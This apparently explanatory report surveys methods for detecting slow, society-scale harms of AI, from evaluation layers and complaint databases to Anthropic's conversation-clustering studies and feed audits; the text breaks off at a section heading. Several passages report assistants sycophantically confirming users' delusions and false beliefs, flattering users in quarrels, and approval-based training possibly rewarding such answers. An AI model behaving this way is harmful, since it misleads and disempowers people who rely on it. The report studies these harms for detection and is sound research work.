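# Detecting slow, society-scale harms of deployed AI systems before they become widespread

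## What are slow, society-scale harms, and why do ordinary AI tests miss them?

Some harms of AI systems do not show in any single output and emerge only after many people have used a system for a long time. A narrowing of public debate may be one of them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now help people draft opinion essays. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave five models from different companies the questions from 195 New York Times debates and compared the models' main arguments with those of 1,039 essays by human writers. One question was whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models answered that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop anxiously pursuing sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued much the same, while others wrote about religious purification, advertisers who exploit social anxiety,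 or how ideas of hygiene differ between cultures. Across all the debates, 65.3% of the human arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models' arguments.

A reviewer who checked the models' answer on cleanliness for errors, abuse or bias would find nothing wrong with it. The loss becomes visible only when someone compares many essays, and it would matter only if many writers relied on the same few models. Kim and colleagues' study doesn't show whether that has happened, because it compared texts and did not measure what readers believe or how many arguments they now come across.

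A slow, society-scale harm is damage that builds up over months or years across a large population and may be invisible in any single use of a system. More hostile politics and weaker ties between people would be examples. Most of the research concerns AI assistants and ranking systems, the software that decides which posts, videos or results a person sees and in what order. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, use the term "accumulative AI risk" for risk that develops through the repetition, ordering, persistence or feedback of people's exchanges with AI. They argue that anyone who alleges a harm must first name the bad outcome and then show that use of the system leads to it, because advice usually aims to change people and some changes are good. For example, they point to studies in which AI companions briefly eased loneliness.

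### Four ways a harm can be slow or hidden

The simplest reason tests miss these harms is that the damage can appear long after the use that caused it. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) calls this delay "manifestation latency" and includes harms that take a generation to appear. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) gives a more modest example, the hypothesis that overuse of technology leaves people feeling isolated, but only after frequent use and in the hours between sessions. If so, a researcher who observed only the sessions would miss the effect.

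A harm can also accumulate from effects too small to notice one at a time. Scientific peer review may offer an example. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, examined reviews at a leading machine learning conference, where AI had written or heavily edited 21% of them. The AI-written reviews put less weight on the clarity and significance of the research, and their scores were on average a full point higher. An author who receives one generous review has no reason to suspect anything. If a fifth of all reviews lean the same way, though, the field's idea of a good paper may begin to move. (The comparison does not prove that AI caused the higher scores, since reviewers who hand over the work may have been more lenient to begin with.)

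Other harms spread to people who never use the system. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) cites experiments in which flattering assistants made users more certain that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to make up, which also hurts the other person. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) combines theory with data from real social networks to examine how an AI system that rewrites people's opinions with a constant slant can shift the view that a whole network settles on. The effect on a society (the global effect) can therefore differ from the effect on one user while everyone else carries on as before (the local effect).

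The last possibility is a threshold after which change continues on its own. For example, some members of an online forum where volunteers answer questions might start asking an AI assistant instead. Little would change at first, but eventually there would be too few questions to keep the volunteers interested. They would leave, answers would get worse, and members who would have preferred the forum would leave too. Withdrawing the assistant then would not bring the volunteers back. Scientists call this dependence on history hysteresis.

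Researchers can study feedback, but thresholds are harder to document. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models writers who adapt their language to a shared AI model while their texts may in turn reshape the model. Li and colleagues note that other experiences and social conditions can weaken a spiral as well as strengthen it. A feedback loop therefore need not escalate, and a claim that a threshold exists needs separate evidence.

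These differences affect how studies should be designed. A one-week trial will miss a delayed harm even if many people take part, and a small trial will miss a tiny effect no matter how long it runs. Comparing users with non-users understates a harm that users pass on, because the non-users are harmed too. If a harm appears only past some threshold, the trend can look reassuringly flat until then.

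### Three layers of evaluation

In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed sorting AI tests into three layers by how much of the context around a model they consider. In their misinformation example, testers at the capability layer measure how often a model produces false statements. At the human interaction layer, researchers study whether users come to believe those statements, which depends on factors such as who the users are and whether the product labels its output. At the systemic impact layer, they study effects on public knowledge and trust in shared media, which also depend on fact-checkers and on how people in a society usually pass on information.

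The proposal borrows from safety engineering. Engineers once certified plants by checking each component for faults, but found that this doesn't work for complex systems, where accidents arise from interactions between parts that each work properly. Likewise, a model can do well at the capability layer and still contribute to damage at the other two. For example, Weidinger and colleagues suggest that knowledge and creative work may become more alike, an effect that may emerge only at scale. Under their proposal, different teams can work on all three layers at once rather than in order.

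Weidinger and Isaac (2023), in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, reported that 85.6% of the evaluations they found dealt with capability, 9.1% with human interaction and 5.3% with systemic impact. They counted only methods already applied to generative AI, so they excluded older research on media and public trust, much of which could be adapted.

Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, extended the review to more than 200 evaluations and looked for reasons for the gaps. AI practitioners know and like automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Many also assume that they can judge a system apart from its setting. Models are also easier to test than their training data and filters, because anyone can send questions to a model through its public interface, while companies keep the data and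 filters private. Finally, companies publish many of their tests when they announce a new model, before there is any widespread use to study.

Commercial motives also discourage developers from testing for these harms. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored how fully developers and outsiders report on matters such as bias, privacy and environmental cost, on a scale from 0 to 3. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' 2.64. One of the ten people interviewed at developers said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Reuel and colleagues left effects on society out of even this study, on the ground that they depend on how others deploy a model. More effort by developers would not fully solve the problem. Weidinger and Isaac regard developers as well placed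 to test capabilities, but look to broader public stakeholders to assess effects on society and the economy.

AI testing had changed only somewhat by late 2026. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) still describes capability benchmarks as the dominant standard. ImpactBench itself tests whether models support or undermine a user's wellbeing in 48,540 six-turn conversations. The ten models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1%. The benchmark goes beyond accuracy on exam questions, but another AI model played the user, so the scores measure how assistants behave without measuring the effects on people.

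In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) distinguish effects by their distance from a system's output. First-order effects are the immediate outputs themselves. Second-order effects are the longer-term results of using the system, such as a change in how people work, and third-order effects are broader changes in society. In their view, benchmarks measure only first-order effects. To study second-order effects, they recommend field tests in which hundreds or thousands of people use randomly assigned versions of a system over days or weeks, while researchers record both what the system writes and what the users do afterwards. Unlike Weidinger's framework, this approach requires repeated sessions. Schwartz and colleagues concede that practitioners see such work as slow and expensive, and that results from even thousands of testers do not automatically add up to knowledge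 about democracy or culture. Field tests therefore leave many questions about third-order effects unanswered.

### The timing dilemma

Waiting for society-level evidence can leave a harmful technology hard to change, a problem David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know about them while they can still change the technology. In a passage the writer Evgeny Morozov quotes in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), Collingridge wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time the need is apparent, the technology is entrenched and change has become expensive, difficult and time-consuming.

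Slow harms are the hard case for this dilemma because the best evidence about them comes from mass use. More than a billion people were already using language models every week when Abdulhai and colleagues wrote. The habits, businesses and school routines that grow up around a ranking formula are harder to change than the formula itself, which a company can alter overnight. Altering the formula also doesn't help once a threshold has been passed. People can improve both sides of the trade-off by finding evidence earlier or by keeping systems easy to correct, but they disagree about how much evidence should be enough to act.

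### Concepts for measuring an effect

To say that a system caused a harm is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the system. The latter, called the counterfactual, can't be observed directly. Li and colleagues give the example of a person who grows more isolated while using an AI assistant. The assistant may have contributed to the isolation, the person may have turned to it out of loneliness, or both. Knowing only that the person's isolation and use of the assistant occurred together isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

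A randomised trial can estimate the counterfactual. Researchers assign people to conditions at random, so the groups are alike on average, and any later difference larger than chance would produce comes from the condition. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, did this with 293 people who each wrote a very short story. Some worked alone, some could request one story idea from an AI model, and some could request up to five. Other people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had help. Stories by people who could request up to five ideas scored 8.1% higher on novelty than stories by people who worked alone. They were also more similar to one another, by about 9% of the range of similarity among the unaided stories. Rating each story on its own would have shown only the gain in novelty.

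Random assignment makes groups comparable only if researchers compare them as they were assigned. Abdulhai and colleagues randomly gave 55 of 100 writers access to an AI model for an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and found nearly 70% more neutral essays with extensive use. But the writers chose how much to use the model. Those with no firm opinion may have relied on it more, in which case part of the difference existed before anyone used it.

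Researchers often express effect sizes in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how far people's scores typically fall from the average, to compare results from different scales. The writers in Doshi and Hauser's study also took a word test of creativity and averaged 77.24, with an SD of 6.48. A gap of 0.65 points between two groups on that test would be an effect of 0.1 SD.

A change of 0.1 SD is close to nothing for one person but can matter a good deal across a population. Suppose hostility towards opponents follows a bell curve, and call people extreme if they are more than 2 SD above the average, as 2.3% are. If everyone becomes more hostile by 0.1 SD, 2.9% pass the same threshold, which makes about 600,000 more extreme people among 100 million adults. By the usual statistical conventions, a simple trial needs about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting so small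 a shift. With 100 in each group, it can reliably detect only effects at least four times as large.

Many of the trials concern engagement-based ranking, the method behind many social media feeds. The system gathers posts it could show a user and predicts, from past behaviour, how likely the user is to like, reply to or share each one. It multiplies each likelihood by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results for each post, and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top. The invented figures below show how much the ranking depends on the weights.

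| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts as much as a like | Score if a reply counts ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| An insult to a political party | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.45 |

The photo ranks first when the weights are equal, but the insult ranks first when replies get more weight, even though nobody at the company set out to promote insults and many of the replies may be angry. The user's reaction then becomes data for the next round of predictions. People who write posts also learn from reactions. Li and colleagues cite research in which people who got approval for expressing moral outrage expressed more of it later. A user's clicks are therefore an uncertain guide to what the user wanted before the feed began to influence them.

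Many of these trials measure affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Two people can dislike each other's parties intensely while disagreeing little about taxes. Researchers usually measure the gap with a feeling thermometer, a survey question on which people rate their warmth towards a group from 0 to 100 degrees. Someone who gives their own party 80 degrees and the other party 30 has a gap of 50. If a change to the feed raises the second rating to 32, the gap falls to 48. If the SD of the gap among all respondents is 25 degrees, that is an effect of 0.08 SD. The gap would fall just as much if the person's rating of their own party dropped by two degrees and their rating of the other stayed the same, so a careful study reports both ratings as well as the gap.

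## What do user reports and usage records reveal?

Some of the earliest evidence of a harm comes from people who report that a system hurt them and from company records of how people use the product. A report describes an outcome, such as a lost job or a broken friendship. Even thousands of reports don't give a rate, though, because nobody knows how many others used the same system without trouble. A company can supply this missing figure, which statisticians call the denominator, by counting every conversation in its records. But those records end when the user closes the window, and most of the outcomes that matter come later.

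### Incident databases and complaints on social media

Several organisations collect reports of AI harms in incident databases. The OECD uses language models to search international news and has catalogued more than 17,000 incidents. The AI Incident Database relies on contributors and holds more than 1,600 reports. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, give these figures and argue that collections based on news and formal documents are slow to pick up what users experience. Such collections also favour sudden events, such as driverless car crashes, because gradual changes, such as a person seeing friends a little less each month, don't make the news.

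Rowe and colleagues at Google collected 5.7 million posts from January 2025 to June 2026 in the 1,000 Reddit forums where posts about AI harms were most common. A language model picked out 575,000 posts that described harm from AI or serious distress about it, summarized each one, and reduced the summaries to brief phrases such as "sycophancy and excessive agreement". After the model had merged duplicates, the team told it to group the 20,000 most common phrases. They gave it no existing list of AI harms because they wanted the categories to reflect what users wrote. The model produced 12 broad categories with 47 subcategories, then assigned every post to one or more of them.

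The team compared the Reddit categories with the MIT AI Risk Repository, in which experts group risks from the research literature into 24 types. The categories fully covered 13 types, partly covered eight and missed three. They also included harms that the MIT list lacks. Delivery drivers complained about pay algorithms they found unpredictable, and office workers complained about the extra work when managers impose AI tools too early. Many users complained that it is hard to keep their data out of AI training.

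Another addition was grief over AI companions that a company had changed or withdrawn, the subject of about 8,500 posts. The weekly number of these posts jumped in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. Rowe and colleagues could see the effect within days. Testing the model's answers would not have revealed this harm, because it came from the model's removal.

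The post counts are less reliable than the categories. When two researchers checked 50 of the posts that the model had selected, only 35 were about AI harms. At that rate, some 170,000 of the 575,000 posts are not about AI harms. Nearly half the posts went into a category for user frustration, which included many routine complaints about products. The monthly total rose over the 18 months, but AI use was also growing, and the study has no user counts from which to calculate a rate per user. Rowe and colleagues therefore also looked at which complaints grew as a share of the total. This removes the effect of overall growth, but a complaint's share can also rise simply because people have started to discuss it more. Reddit users are also younger, better educated, and more often male and American than the general public.

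Missing reports are the bigger problem for detecting slow, society-scale harms. Concentration of power is one of the MIT risks missing from the Reddit categories. More than 70% of the posts were about harm to the person writing, and Rowe and colleagues note that people struggle to connect changes in society with a particular AI product. Someone whose neighbours have become more hostile about politics has little reason to complain about a ranking system. Reports are therefore a promising way to discover harms that people can feel in their own lives, including some that nobody predicted, but they are poorly suited to detecting a narrowing of public opinion.

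### How drug regulators find signals in reports

Medicine regulators also have to work without a denominator. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects to databases such as the US Food and Drug Administration's. Analysts then look for a side effect that makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug, often using a measure called the reporting odds ratio. The same method could work for AI products. In the invented example below, a registry holds 10,000 complaints about companion apps.

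| | Complaints about losing touch with friends | All other complaints |
|---|---|---|
| App A | 40 | 960 |
| All other apps | 100 | 8,900 |

The odds that a complaint about app A concerns lost friendships are 40 to 960, or about 0.042. For the other apps they are 100 to 8,900, or about 0.011. Dividing the first odds by the second, before rounding, gives a reporting odds ratio of 3.7. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval from about 2.6 to 5.4. *Agent-Specific Clinical Profiles of Antibiotic-Associated Encephalopathy*, a study of brain disorders reported after antibiotic use, follows the convention that a ratio counts as a signal if the lower end of this interval is above 1, as it is for app A.

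The ratio doesn't measure risk because it doesn't account for how many people use a product. Forty complaints about app A would be 40 per million users if it had one million users and four per million if it had ten million, but the ratio would be 3.7 in both cases. The antibiotics study therefore doesn't use the ratios to rank drugs by danger. The method also compares products only with one another. If every companion app drew people away from their friends to the same degree, complaints about this would be equally common for all of them and the ratio would be close to 1. A harm shared by a whole class of products could therefore become very widespread without producing a signal.

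Publicity can distort the ratio in either direction. If a newspaper writes about app A and lost friendships, and 40 more users recognise their own experience and complain, the ratio doubles to 7.4 even though the app's effects have not changed. Drug researchers call this notoriety bias. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events associated with selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor antidepressants* warns that it may be a particular problem for psychiatric drugs, because striking events such as suicidal behaviour attract attention and reports. Complaints about AI companions are likely to be subject to the same bias.

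Suppose the article is about a rival app instead and prompts 300 extra complaints about it. These go into the second row of the table, and app A's ratio falls from 3.7 to 0.9. The signal disappears, again with no change in app A. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* lists this kind of masking among the weaknesses of such databases, along with the Weber effect, the tendency of reports to peak just after a product's launch and then decline. The Weber effect is a particular problem for slow harms, which might appear only after most people have stopped reporting.

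Analysts can partly correct for publicity by checking whether a ratio rose before or after the news. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a guide to these methods, recommends this check and adds that recent studies give notoriety bias less weight than earlier ones did. Evidence on how often signals turn out to be real is harder to interpret. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* describes a comparison of 15 pairs of drugs and side effects in which the signals agreed fairly well with the risks found in observational studies. But the researchers chose pairs for which regulators already had good evidence, so the comparison shows that real dangers can produce signals but provides little evidence about how many signals are false alarms.

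### Asking the public to help investigate

Personalisation makes complaints about AI harder to check than complaints about drugs, because two users of the same app may see different things, while everyone who takes a certain pill gets the same substance. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* describes how Ian Russell spent years trying to learn what role technology platforms had played in the death of his 14-year-old daughter, Molly. He had her phone, but the companies were slow to give a coroner data about her last months. Scientists face similar obstacles when they try to reproduce what users report.

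The article supports Nathan Matias and Amy Orben's proposal in *Science* for a public "Bad if true" list of possible digital harms, modelled on the priority lists used in chemicals regulation. Early evidence from severe incidents would be enough to add a harm, which would then move up, down or off the list as more evidence arrived. Scientists could use the list to decide what to study, and companies could start work on a remedy before anyone had proved the harm. But a harm made up of small effects on many people may never cause a severe incident, so there would also need to be another way to add harms to the list.

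Consumer Reports also involves the public in research through its Community Reports projects, in which participants help define a problem, gather data and interpret it. This could supply part of the missing denominator. If 2,000 volunteers all record the price an app offers them, researchers know how many saw a normal price as well as how many saw a high one. But volunteers aren't a random sample of users, and those who already suspect a problem may be the most eager to join.

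### How Anthropic studies conversations without reading them

The companies that run AI assistants don't have to wait for complaints, because they hold the conversations themselves. Few people would want a company's staff to read them, and there are far too many to read anyway. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, present a system that Anthropic, the company behind the assistant Claude, built to get round both problems. Anthropic now calls it Anthropic Insights. It works in five steps:

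1. Claude answers a set question about each conversation in a sample, such as what task the user wants done, and leaves out private details. Ordinary software adds simple facts such as the number of messages.
2. The system converts each answer into a string of numbers so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, and uses these to sort the conversations into groups, or clusters.
3. It discards any cluster that comes from too few accounts or conversations, since a small group might be identifiable.
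4. Claude writes a title and description for each remaining cluster, again without private details. The model then checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.
5. The system arranges the clusters, often thousands of them, under broader headings, and analysts explore the result on a kind of map.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the system on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It put 94% of them under the right heading, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. An analysis of 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a company could afford to repeat it often.

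The system can reveal patterns that no single conversation would. For example, it helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that used Claude to write spam for search engines. It also lets analysts notice uses that nobody had thought to look for, which a test designed in advance can't do. But it treats each conversation separately. If someone consulted Claude every evening for a year and gradually stopped asking friends for advice, each conversation would look ordinary and the system would miss the change.

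### "Who's in Charge?"

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used the system to look for one kind of harm, disempowerment. They call people disempowered if they hold false beliefs about their situation, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. For example, a person might ask whether their partner is manipulative, accept Claude's confident yes, and send a break-up message that Claude wrote.

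The team randomly sampled 1.5 million conversations on consumer accounts from one week in December 2025. A small model first removed those with little relevance, such as requests for coding help, which left about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated three kinds of distortion in each as none, mild, moderate or severe. The table gives the severe rates from Anthropic's summary.

| Kind of distortion | What a severe case looks like | Share of all conversations |
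|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies invented facts | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement | The user relies on Claude to decide what is right and wrong | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions across different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases of each kind were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those on software. In cases of reality distortion, Claude tended to agree too readily with what the user already believed, including elaborate claims of persecution. It seldom made things up. Users actively asked for verdicts and ready-made messages, and they rarely objected to what they got.

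All these figures measure the potential for harm. A doctor could also mislead patients who depend on her advice, but she usually helps them. Whether someone regrets letting Claude write a message depends on their values and on what happened next, and a transcript rarely shows either. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm, such as users who came back to say they regretted sending a message Claude wrote. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably too low, because most people who regret a message don't return to tell the chatbot. However, they had only a handful of confirmed examples to check the ratings of actual distortion against.

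The rates still matter at scale. If people have 100 million conversations a day with a chatbot, a rate of 0.076% means 76,000 of them have severe potential for reality distortion. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that the effects could compound, as people who act on distorted beliefs end up in situations they would not have chosen. That would be the kind of slow harm this report covers, but a study of separate conversations can't test the idea.

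### Why most alarms about rare events are false

A rare problem is hard to count even with an accurate detector. Suppose one conversation in 5,000 has some problem, and a classifier (a program that labels each conversation as having the problem or not) catches 90% of the real cases (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99.9% of the others (its specificity). Among a million conversations there are 200 real cases, and the classifier flags 180 of them. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,800, which is about 1,000 conversations. Only about 15% of the 1,180 flags are correct.

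The classifier's errors also distort the estimated rate. It flags about 1 conversation in 850, so a company that published this figure as the rate would overstate the problem almost sixfold. Errors can also create a false trend. If users began to write in a way that confused the classifier slightly more, and its specificity fell from 99.9% to 99.8%, the number of flags would nearly double even if the problem had not become more common.

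Companies can correct for such errors if they know how often the classifier makes them, but finding out takes a lot of checking. To be 95% confident that fewer than one harmless conversation in 1,000 sets off a false alarm, a company would need to check about 3,000 harmless conversations and find no false alarms. For *Who's in Charge?*, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, including the three kinds of distortion. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That is enough to show that the model and the person applied the scales in roughly the same way, but not to settle the severe rates, which depend on where the model draws the line between moderate and severe. Moderate reality distortion appeared in about 1 in 245 conversations, and if a fifth of those should have counted as severe, the severe rate would double.

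Other errors in the study affect its rates in different directions. In a test, the cheap model that did the first screening wrongly discarded about 12% of relevant conversations, which lowers the rates. It may also have removed some that Opus 4.5 would have flagged by mistake, but the team did not measure this. Sharma and colleagues describe their results as a broad picture and advise against treating them as precise estimates.

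OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15% (with some overlap) may be unusually attached to the chatbot. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% would be at least 1.2 million people. OpenAI acknowledges the base-rate problem in a footnote, comparing its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. It also cautions that small changes in method could alter the figures considerably.

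These percentages can't be compared with Anthropic's, because OpenAI counted users per week and Anthropic counted conversations. The unit makes a large difference, since signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.07% of users but only 0.01% of messages. The figures also don't show that ChatGPT makes anyone ill. Some people in any population of 800 million are psychotic or suicidal in a given week, and OpenAI gives no comparison with similar people who don't use ChatGPT. The figures do show that very many people in distress talk to ChatGPT, so the quality of its answers to them matters. OpenAI estimated that an update had reduced the share of answers that fell short of its own standards by 65% to 80%.

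### A rise over time, and ratings that reward the problem

A single week of conversations can't show whether a problem is growing, so Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which Anthropic keeps longer than ordinary ones. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment increased between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025.

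Claude may have changed, since the rise came shortly after Anthropic released two new models, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise continued gradually over several months, and a new model on its own should have produced a sudden jump. Personal topics also became more common, but that can't be the whole explanation either, because the rate went up within those topics too. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, which would raise the rate without any change in their lives.

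The rise may also reflect only a change in which conversations users chose to rate. Suppose 900 of 1,000 rated conversations are complaints about failed tasks and 50 are potentially disempowering. If a better model halves the failures, only 550 rated conversations remain, and the potentially disempowering share rises from 5% to 9% even though their number hasn't changed. Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility and conclude that the rise probably had several causes. Their data show a rise among rated conversations but don't establish whether it also happened among conversations in general.

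For all three kinds of distortion, users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to the average conversation. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had gone on to act or judge against their own values. But users who had apparently adopted a false belief still rated the conversation highly, presumably because they didn't know the belief was false, so a company that relied on ratings to find this problem would miss it.

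A company that trained its models on such ratings might make the problem worse. To test this, the team examined a preference model, a program developers use in training to predict which answers people will like. They gave Claude 360 prompts chosen to invite disempowering answers and had the preference model pick the best of up to 32 replies. Its picks were about as disempowering as replies chosen without it. The evidence therefore only partly supports the concern that training on approval steadily increases disempowerment. The ratings are also limited evidence, because people who come for reassurance may be generous raters, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer.

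### Letting outsiders ask the questions

Almost everything known from usage records comes from the companies that own them, and those companies choose which questions to ask. In spring 2026, however, Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The researchers wrote the questions and Anthropic ran them through its system. The researchers then received the resulting categories and counts without ever seeing the conversations.

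The Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations the user set the direction, and users usually adapted Claude's output before using it. This is some reassurance that people don't routinely hand over their judgement, and it's compatible with the rare severe cases in *Who's in Charge?*. In early results from Oxford, users felt more positive when Claude was warm, and they pushed back when it refused or disagreed, but this pattern doesn't establish who influenced whom. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time.

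Anthropic gave up most of its control over the findings. It could object on grounds of privacy, confidentiality, misuse or accuracy, but the research groups were free to publish results that embarrassed it. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company altered or withheld between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters it reviewed for each group, mainly to avoid publicising ways around its safeguards. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. However, Anthropic chose groups it already knew, and their access depended on its goodwill. EU law, by contrast, gives some researchers a right to data from very large platforms.

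The method has a more basic limit, according to Anthropic. Claude will find a fault in every conversation if it is asked what went wrong and given no way to answer "nothing". Cluster descriptions also tend to sound worse than the conversations in them, partly because the instructions encourage Claude to name harmful behaviour clearly. For example, ordinary agreement can be labelled "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic therefore advises against using the clusters to estimate how common a harm is, and recommends fixed categories instead. It also notes that its published accuracy tests covered the topics of conversations, not judgements about Claude's behaviour or users' feelings.

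Outsiders have trouble catching such mistakes because they can't read the conversations. The groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats. But people in WildChat use AI more casually than Claude's users do, and some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude conversations. Anthropic withheld the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the wording had misled the model. Each study drew a new random sample, so none of the groups could follow the same users over time.

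Companies have begun to look beyond single messages. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates designed to recognise risk that emerges over time from subtle cues. Outside researchers can study the same person for longer by running trials of AI assistants or asking people to donate their chat histories.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the second approach with 110 adults who used the companion apps Replika and Character.AI. It separated signs that a user relied too heavily on the companion from signs that the user had come to harm, which other studies often merge. Heavy reliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations and visible harm in 10.5%. A monitor that counted every sign of reliance as harm would therefore have greatly exaggerated the problem, although some patterns of reliance often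 occurred together with harm and might serve as a warning.

Even donated histories may be too short to show a slow change. Among the 63 donors in the wider group whose files had usable dates, the average history covered 92 days, but a few very long histories raised that average. Half covered no more than a few hours.

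## What can an outside audit of a ranking system show?

Companies hold the fullest records of what their ranking systems show people, but outsiders can gather some of this evidence. An exposure audit measures what a system shows different users. EU law requires very large platforms to hire auditors, who can ask to see internal documents. Independent researchers can usually only use the system and record what it returns, without seeing inside it. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) calls this black-box access.

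### Four ways to study a feed

An auditor can create fake accounts, called sock puppets, and run them with software. The auditor controls what each account follows and watches, so two accounts can differ in only one respect, such as political leaning. Any consistent difference between their feeds then comes from the system's response to that leaning. But the accounts may not behave like real people, and the system may not detect their intended leaning. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) trained 25 accounts on videos from left-leaning or right-leaning channels, then checked about 60 recommendations per account to see whether TikTok had adapted. It retrained the accounts that failed and dropped those that failed again.

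Real users can also donate their data. After violent clashes at demonstrations in France in October 2026, *Did TikTok fuel the violence of autumn 2026 in France?* (2026) analysed 964,000 public videos about the protests. Videos that showed violence drew 14% of the views. That figure could mean that everyone saw a little violence or that some people saw almost nothing else, so the researchers have asked users to share their watch histories. Donated histories record real people's habits, but donors volunteer, so they may not be typical users. A history also doesn't show what the same person would have seen under a different ranking system.

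A browser extension, a small program that volunteers add to their web browser, can record a feed as it appears, including the recommendations people ignore, which a watch history leaves out. This matters because people may see many extreme videos recommended and click on few. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of 915 people's browsing in which 9.2% watched a video from an extreme channel, but less than 1% of the recommendations they followed were for such videos. Extensions don't work inside phone apps, though, so they miss much of what people see.

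Finally, an auditor can read a system's code if the company publishes it, as X (formerly Twitter) has done. Code can show the steps by which a system selects and orders posts, but not the resulting rankings, which also depend on a trained model's predictions about each user. In the earlier example, an auditor couldn't have learned from the code alone that the insult would outrank the holiday photo. Morosini and colleagues add that X did not release the trained model or the live data, so outsiders can't verify how the system works in practice.

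### The amplification ratio

Suppose 15% of the posts in someone's feed are political insults. The ranking system may have put them there, or the person may follow people who often post insults. To tell the difference, auditors divide exposure under the ranking system by exposure under a neutral baseline. If the same person's feed would contain 10% insults with the newest posts first, this amplification ratio is 15 divided by 10, or 1.5. Researchers often report it as a change of +50%. A ratio of 1, or a change of 0%, means ranking did not change the share of insults.

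There is no single neutral baseline. The invented figures below all describe the same feed with 15% insults.

| Baseline | Insults in the baseline | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Random public posts | 5% | 3.0 |
| Newest posts from accounts the person follows | 10% | 1.5 |
| Most-liked posts on the platform | 20% | 0.75 |
| Posts the person would choose without recommendations | 25% | 0.6 |

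A critic could say that the system triples exposure to insults, and the company could reply that it cuts exposure by 40%. Both would be right, because the critic compares the feed with everything people post and the company compares it with what this person wants. A ratio also doesn't show the amount of exposure. An increase from one post in 10,000 to three in 10,000 triples exposure, but few people would notice it.

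### Twitter's experiment with a holdout group

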